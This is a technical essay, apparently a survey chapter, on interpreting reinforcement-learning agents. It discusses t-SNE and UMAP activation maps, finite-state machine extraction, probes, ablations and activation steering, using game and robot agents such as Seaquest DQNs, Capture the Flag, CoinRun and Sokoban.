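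His changing interpretation shows how easily a unit can seem to have a clear meaning in a single episode, and why it helps to check a reading from one map against other episodes. The group was a run of consecutive moments, and slow changes in the memory could have produced it without any objective.

The evaluation shows that experts can form hypotheses with the tool, but not how many of those hypotheses are correct. One of the three experts had designed the agent and the task and was the main collaborator on the tool. There was no comparison group using videos and printed values, the experts' previous method. Jaunet and colleagues treat the findings as hints to test by other means.

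They report one such test, on an easier task and with a memory of 512 units. They set the less active half of the units to zero and ran 100 episodes. The agent survived for an average of 494 steps, compared with 504 with its full memory, and collected about as many health packs. Much of this memory was apparently unnecessary for the task. They did not report results for removing the more active units or a random half, so the experiment does not show whether the active half was special.

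### A memory one can run and score

*Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (Koul, Fern and Greydanus, 2018) converts the network's memory into a Moore machine, a finite-state machine in which each memory state has one action attached. A table gives the next memory state for every combination of current memory state and observation symbol. Unlike the cluster models of the DQN, this machine can play the game itself, so its score shows how much the simplification has lost.

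The conversion starts with a trained recurrent agent. The researchers record its memory vectors and observation features, then train a small network for each to compress it into a code and reconstruct it. Each entry in a code is −1, 0 or 1. They insert both networks into the agent so that all information passes through the codes, and if necessary retrain the modified agent to match the original's action probabilities. Each distinct memory code that appears during play becomes a state of the machine. A 64-entry code has about 3 × 10³⁰ possible values, but the Pong agent used fewer than 400. A standard algorithm then merges states that always lead to the same actions.

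They first tested the method on artificial tasks in which the smallest correct machine was known. It recovered that machine in 11 of 12 settings. On Atari games, they tried four code sizes for each agent:

| Game | Score of the original agent | Score of the machine | States before merging | States after merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 373–383 | 3–4 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | 26–49 | 24–33 |
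| Boxing | 100 | 97–100 | 1,173–2,621 | 13–14 |
| Breakout | 773 | 377–423 | 1,583–1,898 | 8–11 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,040–1,430 | 1,495–1,931 | 6–12 |

In Breakout, the machine lost points because it failed to press the fire button after clearing the first screen, a moment too rare in the training data for the codes to capture. A t-SNE map could also hide this moment, but there would be no drop in score to reveal the problem.

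In the smallest Pong machine, a given observation symbol always led to the same state, whatever the previous state, so Koul and colleagues concluded that the Pong agent did not need its memory. The Bowling machine had only one observation symbol, so its moves depended on the time step, not the screen.

A good score does not show what the states mean, however. In *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020) found that merging states put frames with quite different meanings into a single state, because the algorithm only has to preserve the actions. They therefore looked for decision points in the unmerged machines, meaning states from which the next state depends on the observation. Some games had very few. One Breakout machine had 2,479 states and four decision points, and both Boxing machines had none, so each was a long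 sequence of moves.

Next, they kept only one branch at each decision point, so the machine ignored the screen. In all seven Atari games they tested, at least one choice of branches kept the full score. In Space Invaders, the machine went from 102 decision points to none and still scored 1,820. This worked because the games were deterministic, so the same moves always produced the same game. In Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task, pruning left 184 of 195 decision points in one machine.

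In Pong, a machine that reacts to the screen without memory and one that follows a memorised sequence without looking at the screen both score 21. A score therefore shows that a machine's rules are sufficient for the games tested, but different rules can achieve the same score. To tell them apart, one has to change the game, for example by adding random delays to the agent's moves, which would disrupt a memorised sequence much more than a policy that reacts to the ball. Paths on a map are ambiguous in the same way, as was the Pacman agent's consistent route.

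## Comparing maps of different agents and training stages

Researchers who propose a new training method often print its map next to those of older methods. If the groups on the new map look tidier, they conclude that the new method has learned a better representation. Others compare early and late stages of training in the same way. These conclusions are harder to justify than those drawn from a single map, because two maps can differ for reasons unrelated to what the networks have learned.

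### Four comparisons from 2026

In *Behavior-Invariant Task Representation Learning with Transformer-based World Models for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study agents that learn from recordings of many related tasks and must then recognise a new task from a short stretch of experience. Their encoder turns each stretch into a task embedding, a list of numbers that the policy receives together with the current state. They drew t-SNE maps of the embeddings from their method, MetaSTAR, and four older methods on Hopper-Param, a set of tasks for a simulated one-legged robot. The MetaSTAR embeddings formed tight groups, one per task, while those of the other methods overlapped. They see this as support for their theory that the encoder captures the task regardless of how the policy that produced the data behaved.

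The training loss partly produces these groups. For two embeddings from the same task, it includes the term ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖², which pulls them together. For two from different tasks, it includes 1/(‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖² + ε), with ε a small constant, which pushes them apart. FOCAL, one of the older methods, uses the same loss and still showed overlap, so the loss alone does not guarantee separate groups. Colouring the points by task does not test whether the encoder ignores differences between policies, because an encoder could separate the tasks and still sort the points within each group by policy. Since each task's data come from one agent's whole training history, one could test this directly by checking whether embeddings of early and late play on the same task are further apart than two embeddings of early play, or two of late play.

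Qian and colleagues also compared the embeddings without a map. In one running task, each version has a target speed between 0 and 3. MetaSTAR's embeddings were closer together for versions with similar target speeds, and the other methods followed this pattern less consistently. This is better evidence than the islands, because the loss pushes any two tasks apart however similar they are. They judged the pattern by eye, but a rank correlation between speed differences and embedding distances would measure it.

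In *S2A2*, Hiratsuka, Yen and Kojima (2026) trained robot arms to find objects by sound. In their exploratory task, two objects look the same and only one makes a sound when moved, so the robot has to shake each in turn. In simulation, a policy network called ACT succeeded in 77% of trials and another, Diffusion Policy, in 44%. On the t-SNE maps, ACT's activations were clearly arranged by the position of the sounding object, while Diffusion Policy's were less clearly arranged. They write that this difference "can be interpreted as the source of the performance difference".

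The way they recorded the activations could also explain the contrast. For ACT, they mapped the output of the part that encodes the robot's observations, including an image of where the sound comes from. For Diffusion Policy, they mapped a middle layer of a network that turns random noise into a sequence of movements, where the observations only guide the process. They also saved one point each time a policy computed new actions, which ACT does at every step and Diffusion Policy at every eighth. A full trial of 700 steps therefore gives 700 points for ACT and about 88 for Diffusion Policy. Unless they thinned the data, ACT's map contains far more nearly identical points from each trial, and these tend to form strands of a single colour. ACT also does not seem to need the image of sound locations for this task, since it still succeeded in 72% of trials without it.

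*CLAW* (Ayalew, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) presents a method, also called CLAW, for learning latent actions from videos without action labels. Each latent action is a list of 32 numbers describing what happened between two consecutive frames. The paper compares CLAW with other methods by running the same recorded transitions from Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game, through each one, making a separate UMAP map for each and colouring the points by the player's command. On CLAW's map, several commands formed distinguishable regions.

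Ayalew and colleagues interpret their maps more cautiously than the other three teams. A command can leave the screen unchanged, as when a player walks into a wall. Among transitions with almost no visible change, about 22% involved a command other than "do nothing". The team therefore expects some colours to mix even in a good representation, and interprets the maps together with nearest-neighbour searches and tests of behaviour. They also point to a t-SNE map of CLAW that agrees with the UMAP one, but this agreement adds little because both methods arrange points by their nearest neighbours.

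In the fourth case, Jajoo and colleagues compared Pointmass maps of an untrained encoder and two trained ones. They present the maps as a qualitative check, but they also conclude from them that the encoder trained only on prediction gives different states similar features, even though t-SNE ignores the features' overall scale.

| What the maps show | Same inputs for every map? | Settings given with the maps |
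|---|---|---|
| Task embeddings (MetaSTAR) | No, in the appendix maps each agent collected its own experience | None |
| Robot policy layers (S2A2) | No, each policy's own trials | PCA start, automatic learning rate, fixed seeds |
| Latent actions (CLAW) | Yes | None |
| State features (Pointmass) | Yes | None |

None of the four gives the perplexity, or UMAP's equivalent, next to its maps.

### What can differ besides the representation

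Two t-SNE maps of the same activations can differ in orientation, layout and grouping. Before attributing a difference between maps to the agents, an analyst should check how much a single agent's maps vary across random seeds.

Two agents can behave identically and still have different maps. Multiplying the incoming weights and bias of any unit in a DQN's last hidden layer by 10 makes its output ten times as large, since max(0, 10x) = 10·max(0, x). Dividing its outgoing weights by 10 then keeps every Q-value the same. The table shows this for a layer of two units and one action, with outgoing weights of 3 and 1 before the first unit is rescaled and 0.3 and 1 after.

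| State | Activations before | Q-value before | Activations after | Q-value after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| L | (1, 0) | 3 | (10, 0) | 3 |
| M | (0, 2) | 2 | (0, 2) | 2 |

K's nearest neighbour is L before the change and M afterwards. t-SNE works from these distances, so it could draw quite different groups for the two versions of the same agent. Dividing every column by its standard deviation before running t-SNE removes this difference, but also gives units that hardly vary the same influence as the rest.

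Scale may account for part of the contrast in Pointmass. With φ(s) as the encoder's list of features for a state, the penalty that Jajoo and colleagues add is

‖E[φ(s)φ(s)ᵀ] − I‖²

where E is the average over states and I is the identity matrix. It is zero when every feature has an average square of 1 and the average product of any two features is 0. The penalty therefore keeps features diverse and also puts them all on the same scale. Without it, a few directions can dominate the distances while the layout of the plane survives in weaker ones. One could rescale the features of the unpenalised encoder to meet the same condition and then redraw its map. If the layout appears, the encoder had kept the information at a smaller scale. If it does not, the information may be missing, or the rescaling may have amplified too much noise.

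Agents also visit different states. A DQN early in training loses its games quickly, so its recording lacks the later situations and its map lacks the corresponding islands, regardless of how its network would represent them. Running every network on the same set of states avoids this problem, as in the Crafter and Pointmass comparisons. But if those states all come from the stronger agent's play, the weaker network has to process screens it never reached in training.

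People choose t-SNE settings by looking at the resulting maps, which can favour the method that is tried with more settings. Suppose one map in five shows clear groups by luck. An analyst who tries five settings for the new method has a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of finding at least one such map. If the analyst tries only the default settings for the older method, the chance is 20%. Choosing the settings before seeing any map, and using the same ones for all methods, prevents this bias.

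### Putting several agents on one map

One remedy is to stack the tables of all the agents and run t-SNE once, so that all points share one optimum and one orientation. This works reasonably well for checkpoints that are close together in a single training run, because each unit usually changes little from one checkpoint to the next. It fails for separate training runs. If two networks are identical except that two units have swapped places, a state with activations (3, 0) in one network has activations (0, 3) in the other. These points are 4.2 apart, although the networks compute the same thing. A joint map would probably show a separate cluster for each agent, and a reader could mistake the separation for a difference in strategy.

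Before comparing two agents, one can rotate one agent's activation space to match the other's as closely as possible on a shared set of states. A rotation in 512 dimensions has 130,816 free angles, so it can make even unrelated activations look similar on the states used to fit it. The comparison therefore needs a separate set of states.

A remedy that takes less work is to start the second map from the finished positions of the same states in the first. Matching points stay roughly in place, which makes changes easy to follow. Some of that stability is an artefact, because t-SNE tends to stop at an optimum near its starting point. To check how much, the analyst can shuffle the rows of the second table and start from the same positions. Any likeness to the first map that remains after shuffling comes from the starting positions.

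A stronger version adds a term to the cost that holds each point near a reference position yᵢ⁰, such as its place on the previous checkpoint's map:

C + λ·Σᵢ ‖yᵢ − yᵢ⁰‖²

The analyst's choice of λ largely determines how much change the maps show. The new term pulls a point back towards its reference position with a force of 2λ times its displacement. In t-SNE's own gradient, d/(1 + d²) is never more than 1/2, and the affinities of one point add up to about 1/n, so the attraction on a point is at most about 4 · (1/n) · (1/2) = 2/n. This attraction can therefore move a point at most about 1/(λn) from its reference position. With λ = 1/n, that is one unit on a map that may be a hundred units wide, so the layout will look stable however much the network has changed. With λ a hundred times smaller, points can cross the whole map.

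Parametric methods train a function, usually a neural network, that turns an activation vector into a map position. Once trained, the function can place the states of a later checkpoint on the same map. However, it has learned only the groups in its training data, so if the later checkpoint represents states in a new way, it may place them on top of an unrelated cluster. It also needs each activation column to keep the same meaning across networks, so it is no better suited to comparing separate training runs than a joint map is.

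In *Learning Policy Representations for Steerable Behavior Synthesis*, Li, Rozada and Ribeiro (2026) turn each policy into a single vector. The same encoder takes a sample of the states each policy visits and the actions it takes there, and forms a weighted sum of learned features, so all the vectors share the same axes. The vectors describe what the policies do, not their hidden activations. Training also places policies with similar returns closer together than policies with very different returns, so a group of good policies on a map of these vectors would mostly confirm that the training had worked.

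One can compare two agents without a map by running both networks on the same states, finding each state's ten nearest neighbours in each network's activation space, and counting how many neighbours the two lists share. Rotating an activation space or reordering its units does not affect this count. The baseline is the overlap between two training runs of the same method, since even these will not agree perfectly.

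### Whether tidier maps go with higher rewards

The four papers also report how well their agents performed, so one can check whether the agent with the better-looking map did better.

| Comparison | What the team saw on the maps | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| MetaSTAR and older methods, Ant-Dir (a four-legged robot) | Older methods overlap more | 230, against 149 for the best older method |
| MetaSTAR and older methods, Hopper-Param | Older methods overlap more | 279, against 289 for UNICORN, one of the older methods |
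| ACT and Diffusion Policy, exploratory task | ACT is more clearly structured | 77% against 44% |
| CLAW and CoMo, an older method, collecting wood in Crafter | CLAW has regions for several commands | 86.0% against 80.5% |

The method with the tidier map has a clear advantage only in the first and third rows. On Hopper-Param, the task Qian and colleagues mapped in their main text, MetaSTAR did not have the highest return. The gap of 10 points is smaller than the reported spread of more than 20, so the methods may be equally good there. The maps of Ant-Dir and Hopper-Param were judged the same way, but only Ant-Dir had a large difference in reward.

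The Crafter difference is also uncertain. With 200 trials for each method, the 5.5-point gap is about one and a half times its standard error. CLAW did collect more wood on average, 4.46 pieces against 3.01. We have good reason to expect a link between neighbourhoods and success in this experiment, because the policy outputs a latent action and the program looks up the nearest one with a known command. If neighbours in the latent space had different commands, the agent would often make the wrong move. But the lookup measures distance in the space of 32 numbers, so the link is with neighbours in that space, not on the map.

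ACT's advantage over Diffusion Policy reversed on another task, in which the robot has to pick the object making a sound and then choose a box according to the type of sound. Diffusion Policy succeeded in 90% of trials and ACT in 79%. If structure in the activations explained the difference in success rates, Diffusion Policy should have the clearer map on this task. Hiratsuka and colleagues print both maps in their appendix but do not compare them.

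In Pointmass, average returns were higher with the penalty than without it, which is consistent with the better layout on the map. But the full method scored 890 when the goal was the top left corner of the plane and 193 when it was the bottom right. Both scores come from the same kind of encoder, so an agent may not be able to reach every part of the plane even when the map captures its layout.

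All these comparisons are between whole systems, and reward depends on much more than the encoder. When Qian and colleagues removed a safeguard from MetaSTAR's policy training, returns on Hopper-Param rose slightly, even though the safeguard is not part of the encoder's loss. A better test would be to train the same method many times and run every network on one fixed set of states. Researchers could then measure how well the groups separate in activation space, for example with the silhouette score, and correlate this with return across the runs. All runs should be at the same stage of training, because separation and reward may both increase over time without being connected. These papers usually have three or four runs per method, which is too few. With four runs, a correlation has to exceed 0.95 to be significant at the 5% level, while with 20 runs 0.44 is enough.

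### What to report with a map

A reader can judge a map of an agent, or redraw it, only with the following information:

- **Layer.** Name the layer and its number of units, and say whether the vectors are averages over time steps or parts of the input. When comparing different architectures, explain why the chosen layers correspond.
- **Sampling.** Say whose play supplied the states, how many episodes and training runs they come from, and whether the table keeps every decision or only some. State whether all the maps use the same states.
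- **Preprocessing.** Report any rescaling of the columns, and the number of principal components with the share of variance they keep.
- **Perplexity.** Give the value together with the number of rows, and show at least one other value. For UMAP, give the number of neighbours and the minimum distance.
- **Initialisation.** Say whether the points started from PCA, from random positions or from another map. If a penalty held them in place, give its strength.
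- **Seeds.** Report how many maps were made and how one was chosen for print. A fixed seed lets others reproduce a picture but does not show that its groups are stable. Seeds for t-SNE and seeds for training the agent need separate counts.
- **Quality scores.** Give neighbour recall and the distance correlation for each map. If the text says that one agent's groups are better separated, add the separation measured in activation space, with its spread over training runs.

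## Whether the agent uses what the map shows

In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine that shoots sharks and enemy submarines, picks up divers and has to surface before its oxygen runs out. Surfacing with at least one diver on board refills the tank, surfacing with six also earns a bonus, and surfacing with none costs a life. When Zahavy and colleagues mapped a DQN's activations, states with a diver on board formed groups of their own. Even so, the agent did not seem to have learned what divers are for. Its predicted values did not rise when a diver was within reach or on board, it never collected more than two, and it sometimes shot at divers as if they were enemies.

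The groups show that the activations differ when a diver is on board. Some difference is expected, because a few pixels on the screen show whether the submarine has a diver. The flat values don't prove that the agent ignores divers, because an agent that never brings up six of them earns no reward for them. A diver does let it refuel and play on, but if the oxygen lasts another 20 seconds, or 300 decisions, any reward after that is discounted to at most 0.99³⁰⁰, or 5%, of its size. Discounting doesn't explain why the values also failed to rise in states close to refuelling.

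The agent had also learned not to surface completely without a diver. With one on board, it kept shooting until its oxygen was low, then surfaced to refill it. Its moves therefore seem to depend on the diver, or on something correlated with having one, even though its value estimates do not. This is possible because two states can have the same value but different best actions.

"The agent tracks the diver" can therefore mean any of these:

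- The fact is decodable, meaning that a model can predict it from the activation vectors of new episodes better than chance.
- The network represents the fact, meaning that training has put it into a form that later layers can easily read, such as a direction in activation space.
- The policy depends on the fact, meaning that the agent acts differently if one changes how the network encodes the fact and leaves everything else alone.

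The weakest claim is that a fact about the game can be decoded from the agent's activations. A DQN computes its activations from the screen, and a powerful enough model could decode anything visible from the pixels alone. There is no agreed threshold for saying that the network represents the fact, but a reasonable minimum is that a simple model can decode it better from the activations than from the raw input or from the activations of an untrained network. Neither claim implies that the policy depends on the fact, since the output layer may not use the direction that encodes it.

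### Probes

A probe is a small model that predicts a known fact about the game state from the activation vector. For a yes-or-no fact, the usual choice is logistic regression, which computes

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + Σⱼ wⱼ·hⱼ)))

The analyst labels the recorded rows, for example with 1 if a diver is on board and 0 if not, and adjusts b and the weights w until the probe gives the correct answers high probabilities. The agent's own weights stay fixed. Such a probe is linear because it only measures how far the vector lies along one direction. A larger probe might compute the fact from information that the network merely passes on.

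Even a linear probe can overfit. With 512 weights and a constant, it can reproduce any labelling of 513 rows, including a random one, barring coincidences in the data. With 1,026 rows, it can still reproduce a random labelling half the time. In recorded play, splitting the rows at random puts near-copies of the training rows in the test set, so an overfitted probe can still score well. Each episode should therefore go entirely into either the training set or the test set. As a further check, the analyst can give each episode the labels of another, which should reduce the score to chance.

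Accuracy can be misleading when a fact is rare. If a diver is on board in 5% of the rows, a probe that always predicts "no" is right 95% of the time. A common remedy is to use the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that the probe gives a higher probability to a random row where the fact holds than to a random row where it does not, so guessing gives an AUC of 50%.

A probe can succeed when the map shows no group, because it can give any unit as much weight as helps predict the labels, while the distances behind the map weight all units equally. Suppose 511 units vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, and the last unit is 0.1 when a diver is on board and 0 otherwise. With a weight of 100 on that unit and b at −5, the probe gives "yes" a probability of 99.3% with a diver and 0.7% without one. But the average squared distance between two rows is 1,022 if they have the same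 answer and 1,022.01 if they don't. t-SNE therefore has almost nothing to separate the two groups by, and cutting the table to 50 principal components would remove the unit altogether.

### What the Capture the Flag agents encode

Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues at DeepMind (2018) combined a map with probes on a large scale in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*. They trained agents to play Capture the Flag in a modified version of the shooting game Quake III Arena. Two teams try to take each other's flag and bring it back to their own base, in a new, randomly generated arena every game. The agents see only the pixels from their own viewpoint and have a recurrent memory. The best agent, FTW ("For The Win"), won more games than strong human players.

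On a t-SNE map of the FTW agent's memory, points with the same combination of flag status, type of room and respawn state (whether the agent was waiting to re-enter the game) clustered. The team then trained linear probes for 200 facts taken from the game engine. These were the answers to 40 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the agent was holding the flag, each asked about five moments ranging from 20 frames in the past to 20 frames in the future. The probes used 4.5 million game situations, equivalent to 1,000 full games seen by one player, and the team split the data by episode when testing them.

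The probe detected whether both flags were lying loose away from their bases with an AUC of 91% on the FTW agent and 70% on an agent trained by self-play. The screen displays the flags' status, so the network does not have to infer all of this from events in the arena. But the self-play agent saw the same display, so the display alone does not explain the difference. The agents' architecture and training both differed, and either could be responsible. The team also probed an untrained FTW network as a baseline.

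In the FTW agent, the team found four units that each matched a fact about the game in more than 97% of 450,000 time steps, compared with two in the self-play agent. One of the four was active only when the agent's teammate held the flag. After 45,000 training games this information was spread over many units, and by about 200,000 games a single unit carried it. Accuracy is a lenient criterion for rare facts, since a unit that was never active would pass the 97% threshold for any fact that holds less than 3% of the time.

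Jaderberg and colleagues say that the agent "has knowledge of" a fact if logistic regression can model it accurately. Their results show a great deal of knowledge in this sense, but the definition requires only that the fact can be decoded from the agent's activations. A unit could track perfectly whether the teammate has the flag and still have no influence on where the agent runs. One could test for influence by holding that unit at its inactive value while the teammate carries the flag and checking whether the agent still supports the teammate as usual.

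### Removing units

The simplest intervention on a network is ablation: setting the outputs of some units to zero, then running the agent. Meyes, Schneider and Meisen (2020) combined ablation with maps of activation space in *How Do You Act?*. They trained one agent on each of three control tasks: swinging up a pendulum, swinging up a pole attached to a moving cart, and balancing a pole on a cart. The network that chose the actions had hidden layers of 400 and 300 units. They ablated a block of between 5% and 90% of a layer at a time, moving the block along the layer in steps of 10 units.

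On average, the agents did worse the more units they lost, but the effect depended on the layer and the task. In the balancing task, removing up to half of the first layer generally had no effect, while removing a small part of the second layer sharply reduced performance. In the swing-up tasks, some ablations raised the reward. Damage to the first layer hurt both tasks with a swing-up, and damage to the second hurt both tasks with a cart, so Meyes and colleagues suggest that the first layer is responsible for the swing-up and the second for controlling the cart. This is a guess based on three tasks with one agent each, and it is worth testing on more agents.

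They then used UMAP to plot the layer's activations over an episode of 1,000 steps, for the intact and the damaged agent together. In the cart-pole swing-up, the intact agent's points followed one path while the pole swung up, and jumped to another when the cart reversed at the end of its rail. While the agent balanced the pole, the points alternated between two paths. When an ablation made the agent drop the pole, the damaged agent's points left these paths. In one case the pole kept spinning until the end of the episode, and the points formed a ring.

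Meyes and colleagues conclude that leaving the usual path is fatal to the agent's performance. But the agent could also drop its pole first and leave the path as a result, because a spinning pole gives the network different inputs and would change the activations of even an undamaged network. Running the damaged agent's states through the intact network would distinguish the two explanations. If the intact network's points also formed a ring, the ring would reflect the spinning pole rather than the damage. *Ablation of a Robot's Brain* (2018) avoids the problem by comparing a network's outputs for the same images before and after removing each of ten groups of units.

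Meyes and colleagues also suggest that the same state may produce different activations depending on when it occurs. The network they describe has no memory, so identical inputs must give identical activations. But the cart keeps changing direction while the agent balances the pole, so two states with the pole in almost the same position can differ in velocity, which is enough to put them on different paths.

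Ablation has two weaknesses as a test of use. First, removing units can make the agent play worse even if those units carried no information. For example, a unit whose output is always 5 carries no information about the game, but setting it to zero shifts each Q-value by five times the unit's weight to it, which may change the agent's move. Replacing the output with its average avoids this. Second, the agent may play just as well after the ablation even though it uses the fact, because other units may carry it too.

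### Blinding an agent to one hazard

A more specific test is to remove one feature and predict which failures will follow. Researchers did this with an agent for CoinRun, a game with randomly generated levels in which a character runs and jumps towards a coin while avoiding buzzsaws and moving enemies. They looked for patterns across the units of one convolutional layer, found some that responded to particular objects, and measured how each pattern contributed to the predicted value. They then edited the network's weights by hand to stop it detecting either buzzsaws or enemies moving left, and had each version play 10,000 levels.

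| Version of the agent | Failed at a buzzsaw | Failed at an enemy moving left | Failed at an enemy moving right | Other failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Blind to buzzsaws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Blind to enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |

Each edit increased the failures it was expected to increase and left nearly all the others unchanged. The exception was a rise in collisions with enemies moving right, which may have occurred because enemies can turn round. General damage to the network would have increased failures of every kind, so these results are strong evidence that the agent used these features to avoid the hazards.

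For comparison, the researchers also made the buzzsaws invisible and left the network intact. The agent then failed at them in 32.2% of levels. Editing the feature had about two fifths of the effect of making the buzzsaws invisible, so the network must have other ways of detecting them.

### Changing the scene

Altering the game without changing the network shows whether the agent responds to a feature at all. In *Towards Better Interpretability in Deep Q-Networks*, Annasamy and Sycara (2018) ran this test on an agent whose t-SNE maps looked unusually orderly. Their network turns each game state into a vector of 256 numbers and compares it with stored vectors called keys. Each action has 20 keys, and each key stands for one level of expected return. The Q-value of an action is the average of these levels, weighted by how well the state matches each key.

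On the maps, the states formed well-separated groups around the keys, while an ordinary agent's states were harder to separate. The architecture encourages this separation, because the keys act as cluster centres during training and one term of the loss pushes different states towards different keys. The agent also scored 6,132 points in Ms Pacman after 10 million frames, against 2,251 for the team's own version of a standard method.

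Annasamy and Sycara also trained the network to redraw the screen from its vectors, so they could turn a key back into a picture. In Ms Pacman, these pictures showed yellow blobs in many places, apparently positions of the player's character, so they suspected that the agent had memorised where to make each move. They tested this by placing an extra pellet next to a route the agent had followed in training. The agent passed it by and continued its usual moves with high confidence. In Space Invaders, the agent had learned to clear a triangle of ships by shooting from the far left. When they turned the triangle upside down, the agent shot from the left again and failed to clear the ships.

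The activations can therefore form tidy groups by action and expected return even if the policy repeats its training. The evidence for memorisation is limited, however, because the two researchers built only a few altered scenes by hand. They also chose moves by matching the screen to the redrawn keys, and measured how often the agent's moves agreed with these. The highest agreement was 31%, compared with 11% for random choices among nine actions. They had said that 80–90% would indicate memorised arrangements of objects, but poor redrawings could have lowered the measured agreement.

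The agent may not have encoded the extra pellet, as Annasamy and Sycara suspect, or it may have encoded the pellet but not acted on it. Training a probe to detect pellets in that part of the maze could show which happened.

### Steering an agent in Sokoban

Researchers can also shift the activations in a chosen direction and predict how the agent's behaviour will change. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) combines this with probes to test whether an agent plans ahead in Sokoban. In this puzzle, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8 × 8 board, and a careless push can make the level unsolvable. The agent has no explicit model of the game. Its recurrent memory has three layers, each with 32 numbers for every square of the board.

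The team guessed from the rules that two facts about each square would be useful for a plan: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each has five possible answers: up, down, left, right and never. A probe computes a score for each answer from the square's 32 numbers, so it needs only 160 weights. The team trained the probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 others. Since "never" is the right answer for most squares, they measured performance on each answer separately and averaged the five results.

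The probes did far better than others that read the same square of the raw board. This baseline was easy to beat, because the contents of one square are little help in predicting where the agent will go, whereas the agent's memory at that square can hold information from the whole board. Stronger evidence came when the team made the agent stand still for five steps before its first move. The probes' predictions of its later behaviour kept improving, although the board did not change.

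To test whether the agent used these facts, the team built levels with a short and a long solution. Left alone, the agent took the short one. The team then added the probe's weight vector for "never" to the memory of squares on the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction to the first square of the long route:

new memory of the square = old memory + w(answer)

An intervention counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, the team added vectors of similar length from untrained, random probes. Each figure covers 200 levels and averages the results from five probes.

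| Layer of the memory | Agent takes the long way round: trained probes | Random probes | Agent pushes a box the long way: trained probes | Random probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

This is better evidence of use than a drop in score, because random damage rarely makes an agent carry out a particular worse solution from start to finish. The random vectors succeeded surprisingly often in the walking levels, and their results varied widely between probes, with standard deviations of 33 to 38 percentage points. The trained probes still did much better, though their advantage for boxes in the first layer was only about 25 points.

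Bush and colleagues define planning as forming plans, evaluating their consequences and acting on them. The interventions show that the agent acts on the routes encoded in its memory. The evidence that it evaluates them comes more from examples in which the probes first show a blocked route and then a detour. In checkpoints from early in training, the better the probes could read the two facts, the more extra levels the agent solved when it had time to stand still first.

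A t-SNE map would have helped little here. It would have combined all 2,048 numbers in a layer into one point for each moment, so the plan for a particular square would not have been visible. Because the memory has the same layout as the board, the team could draw the decoded plan on the board itself.

### From a group of diver states to a test

The Seaquest map suggests the hypothesis that the DQN decides whether to surface using the on-screen sign that a diver is on board. This can be tested with the same tools. The DQN's input is only the last four frames, so once the pickup is no longer in them, the agent can respond only to that sign or to something that tends to accompany it.

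The analyst first trains a probe for "diver on board" on half of the episodes, tests it on the rest, and compares its score with that of a probe on an untrained network. If the two probes score equally well, the group on the map is not evidence that training taught the network anything about divers. The policy might still depend on the sign that a diver is on board, so the analyst continues testing.

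Next, the analyst collects screens in which the oxygen is low, the submarine is just below the surface and a diver is on board. The analyst removes the sign of the diver from all four stacked pictures of each screen, leaving the oxygen, the enemies and the submarine's position unchanged, and records whether the action with the highest Q-value still moves the submarine up. As a control, the analyst also removes an equally large patch of pixels elsewhere, because any unusual edit may disturb the network.

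Suppose there are 500 such screens. If removing the sign stops the agent from going up in 300 of them and the control patch does so in only 20, the hypothesis has passed a demanding test. If the figures are 22 and 20, the hypothesis is refuted for these situations, even if the group on the map is clear and the probe is accurate. The agent may then be relying on something else that usually accompanies a diver. The analyst should write down before the test how large a difference would support the hypothesis.

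An edit of the activations can show whether the direction found by the probe matters for the choice. If s = b + Σⱼ wⱼ·hⱼ is the probe's score for a game state, then

h′ = h − (2s / ‖w‖²)·w

has the score −s, so the probe gives the opposite answer. No other edit reverses the score with a smaller change in the vector. As the output layer only forms weighted sums, one can calculate the new Q-values directly. The table shows a network with two hidden units, a probe with weights (4, 0) and b = −2, and output weights of (0.6, 1) for "up" and (0.1, 1.2) for "down".

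| | Activation vector | Probe score | Q of "up" | Q of "down" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | (1, 0.5) | 2 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| After the edit | (0, 0.5) | −2 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The agent now prefers to go down. If both actions had the same output weight on the first unit, the edit would have changed both Q-values equally and left the choice unchanged, even though the probe would have been just as accurate. In a real network, the edit can produce negative activations, which a rectifier cannot output, so the analyst should set them to zero and check that the probe's output still changes. As a control, the analyst should make edits of the same length in random directions.

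If removing the sign changes the agent's move but the edit does not, the agent uses information about the diver that lies along a different direction from the one the probe found. If only the edit changes the move, the probe's direction probably also encodes something else, such as the oxygen level, which the probe picked up because it varies with the diver in recorded play.

### Maps as a source of hypotheses

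Probes can only find facts that someone has thought of labelling. People who knew the games came up with the 40 questions about Capture the Flag and the two facts about Sokoban. A map needs no labels, so it can draw attention to states nobody was looking for, such as the Breakout states caused by an emulator bug. Probably nobody would have trained a probe for those beforehand. Pictures also led Annasamy and Sycara to the altered scenes that revealed their agent's habits. A hypothesis from a misleading picture can still be worth testing, as long as the test does not rely on the picture.

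The objection is that a striking picture influences which hypotheses people test. An analyst who sees an island of diver states will probably test whether the agent uses the diver, and not the oxygen level, the direction of the nearest shark or anything else that forms no island. No one would notice the small unit in the probe example, even if every decision depended on it. People also tend to name an island after whatever its screens most obviously share, and then look for evidence that the name is right. Many hypotheses drawn from pictures are never tested, as Atrey and colleagues found for saliency maps.

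Judging by eye is unreliable even when people are careful. In the CoinRun study, two researchers rated how interpretable agents' features were without being told how many levels each agent had trained on. For one agent trained on 100 levels, one researcher found 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other found 8.75%.

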